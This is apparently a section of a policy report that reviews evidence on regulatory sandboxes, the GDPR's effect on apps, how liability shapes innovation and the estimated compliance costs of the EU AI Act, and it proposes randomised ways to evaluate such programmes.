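The EU's AI sandboxes follow a model that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2015 for financial technology firms. A firm that wins a place tries its product on a limited number of customers for six months, with advice from a case officer, and can then apply for permanent authorisation. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) covers the first five intakes, from November 2016 to April 2019.

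The FCA admitted 118 of 375 applicants, choosing those with genuine innovations that would benefit consumers. A simple comparison with other start-ups would therefore attribute the effect of this selection to the sandbox. To reduce this problem, Cornelli and colleagues compared start-ups that had already entered with those that would enter later, since the FCA had chosen both. Their main sample had 56 firms. They estimated that entry increased the capital a firm raised over the following two years by about 15 per cent, or $700,000.

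A comparison of 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms outside the sandbox, matched by age, industry and location, gave almost the same result. About 75 per cent of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60 per cent of the others.

The 15 per cent estimate is imprecise because it depends partly on the unit used to measure funding. Firms raised money in only about 6 per cent of quarters, so most of the amounts are zero, and zero has no logarithm. Cornelli and colleagues therefore added one to every amount before taking logarithms. On that scale, going from nothing to $1 million is a rise of 13.8 if the amounts are in dollars but only 0.7 if they are in millions. The researchers report that other methods of handling the zeros also gave a positive effect. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter is a sounder measure, and it rose by 3.1 percentage points, or about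 half.

Comparing early and late entrants doesn't entirely remove the selection problem. The researchers warn that entry is not random. A firm may apply when its product is nearly ready, which is also when investors become interested, or it may put off raising money until the FCA has admitted it. The FCA doesn't publish the names of rejected firms, so outsiders can't compare firms that narrowly won a place with those that narrowly missed one.

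The pattern of gains suggests that the sandbox was useful. Small and young firms gained most, and much of the extra money came from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. One would expect this pattern if the sandbox gave investors information and firms legal help.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about the same programme. They found that sandbox companies did better than similar outsiders, but no better after entering than before, which suggests that the FCA chose strong companies but did little to strengthen them. However, the samples were small (46 sandbox companies in the analysis of annual accounts and 38 in the analysis of fundraising), so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain.

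The researchers also found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more fast-growing companies started up in the same industry and raised more money. This may be because other firms could copy solutions that the FCA had accepted. If so, comparing firms inside and outside the sandbox understates its benefits, because those outside gained too. But the FCA may instead have favoured firms in industries that were about to grow.

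The value of a sandbox to an AI company depends largely on whether the company needs permission to sell. Many financial firms can't trade without authorisation, so a sandbox that makes approval easier is valuable to them and their investors. Makers of X-ray software also need approval before they can sell. The provider of a recruitment tool in the EU can assess its own product, so an exit report from an AI sandbox will probably impress its investors less. Neither study measured losses to customers, so a firm that raised millions for a harmful product would count as a success in both.

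### Data protection and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a test case for compulsory safeguards. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that new app releases then fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that in the long run the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

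These losses don't account for the value of privacy. NBER, the research organisation that circulated the study, says in its summary, *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, that the law also made apps less intrusive.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was acting against apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, and app downloads rose by about 16 per cent between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018.

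Apple's store is an imperfect comparison because, as the University of Oxford researchers explain, Apple charged developers $99 a year and had always removed outdated apps, so it had fewer neglected apps for a new law to push out. Still, Google's clean-up makes the one-third figure unreliable. Deletions can't directly explain the fall in new apps, but Google's tighter reviews and changes to how its store recommended apps might. The law probably discouraged some developers, but these data can't show how many.

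The number of apps is also a crude measure of innovation, because some of the apps that disappeared were copies of others. The GDPR applied to a very wide range of products, including hobby projects that earned nothing. A few days of legal work can be enough to shut down a free app, but not a recruitment tool that sells for thousands of pounds. The study is therefore better evidence that broad rules could deter free or experimental AI tools than that the EU's duties for high-risk systems could deter those systems.

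### When safety fears and lawsuits change what companies invent

Pressure for safety can steer invention towards reducing risk. In late 2009, the American media reported that CT scanners had given patients far too much radiation. Galasso and Luo (2019) studied patents and US regulatory clearances in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* and found that manufacturers responded by developing more technology to reduce the risk and releasing more new products. In an article for the Brookings Institution, they add that work on radiation safety grew substantially compared with work on other qualities, such as image sharpness.

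In this case the pressure came mainly from publicity. Hospitals understood the danger and engineers could measure the dose, so a safer scanner was easy to sell. AI vendors would have a similar incentive to reduce faults that tests can measure, such as false matches in face recognition, but much less incentive to reduce harms that are hard to detect, such as slightly worse legal advice.

Lawsuits have had a more mixed effect. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after product liability suits, leading medical device firms introduced fewer new products in the categories concerned, even when they were not sued themselves. Patenting and new products in other categories didn't decline. Patients may have waited longer for some devices, and it is unclear how many of those devices would have been unsafe.

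Liability can do more damage to innovation when it falls on suppliers. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo examined companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. These companies earned little from implants but suddenly faced a much greater risk of large lawsuits. Invention of new implants then fell sharply, but invention of new polymers did not. Many AI applications also depend on a few suppliers, the developers of general-purpose models. If the law made a model developer pay for every failure of a medical chatbot built on its model, the developer might refuse medical customers. That is less likely if the chatbot's vendor is responsible for faults it could have found by testing.

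### What compliance with the AI Act might cost

The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so all estimates of their cost are forecasts. The best-known ones date from 2021 and concern the first draft of the law. For a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's cost.

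A study for the Commission led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, gave a higher figure of about €29,000, or 17 per cent, for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. A company with no quality management system would also have to pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often criticises technology regulation, used the CEPS figures to predict a €31 billion cost to the European economy over five years. CEPS researchers objected that this estimate applied the 17 per cent extra cost to all AI spending, although they expected only 5 to 15 per cent of systems to be high-risk. If one system in ten is high-risk, the average extra cost across all AI is at most about 1.7 per cent.

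The Center's other headline figure, up to €400,000 for a small firm with a high-risk product, is easier to defend. It is roughly the highest cost of setting up a quality management system plus one year's maintenance. But it applies only to a firm that has no such system already, and since July 2026 all small and medium-sized firms have been allowed to use a simplified one.

The average cost estimates therefore reveal little about the firms most at risk, which are start-ups that must recover the whole cost from a single product. None of the estimates subtracts what companies save by finding faults early. Spain could have supplied real figures from its sandbox but gave none when the pilot closed.

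Voluntary testing of the kind done in Singapore's pilot is much cheaper, but it covers only the risks that each organisation chooses.

### How to find out more

Programmes with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery. Officials would first reject products that are unsafe to try or unlikely to benefit, then draw names from the rest. Winners and losers would be alike on average, so later differences would be due to the programme or to chance. Losing applicants could enter a year later and serve as the comparison group until then. Evaluators should check whether any delayed a launch while they waited, because that might make the programme look better than it is.

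The groups have to be fairly large. Suppose that a programme raises the share of firms that survive from 60 to 75 per cent, the gap that Cornelli and colleagues found. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, evaluators need this many firms in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

That makes about 300 firms in all. Spain's sandbox, with 44 applicants, was far too small. The FCA's first five intakes attracted 375 applicants, which might have been just enough if most had been eligible. EU countries could reach 300 firms within a year or two if they ran their AI sandboxes to a common plan and pooled the results.

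Evaluators should also publish a list of the main outcomes they will measure before the programme begins. If they examine 20 unrelated outcomes for a programme that has no effect, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the 5 per cent level. Two or three commercial outcomes would be enough, such as sales, investment and time to market.

Harm is harder to measure. Counts of known faults can mislead, because firms in a testing programme will discover more of their own. Serious incidents are rare, so detecting a fall from 2 per cent of products a year to 1 per cent would take about 2,300 products in each group. A better method is for an independent laboratory to give products from both groups the same secret test a year later and compare their error rates. If a company withdraws a product because testing showed it was dangerous, the evaluators should record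 both the lost sales and the harm avoided.

Some agencies will not accept a lottery, especially for research grants. They could instead give researchers confidential access to applicants' scores, so that they can compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below. Howell (2017) used this method to study American energy research grants and found that a grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of attracting venture capital.

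Governments could use their own purchasing to test how safeguards affect adoption. NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, agreed to support the evaluation of AI that US federal agencies buy. The government could give the test results to a randomly chosen half of purchasing teams and to the rest a year later, as long as every team received urgent safety warnings immediately. Researchers would then compare what the teams bought, what they rejected and how well the products worked.
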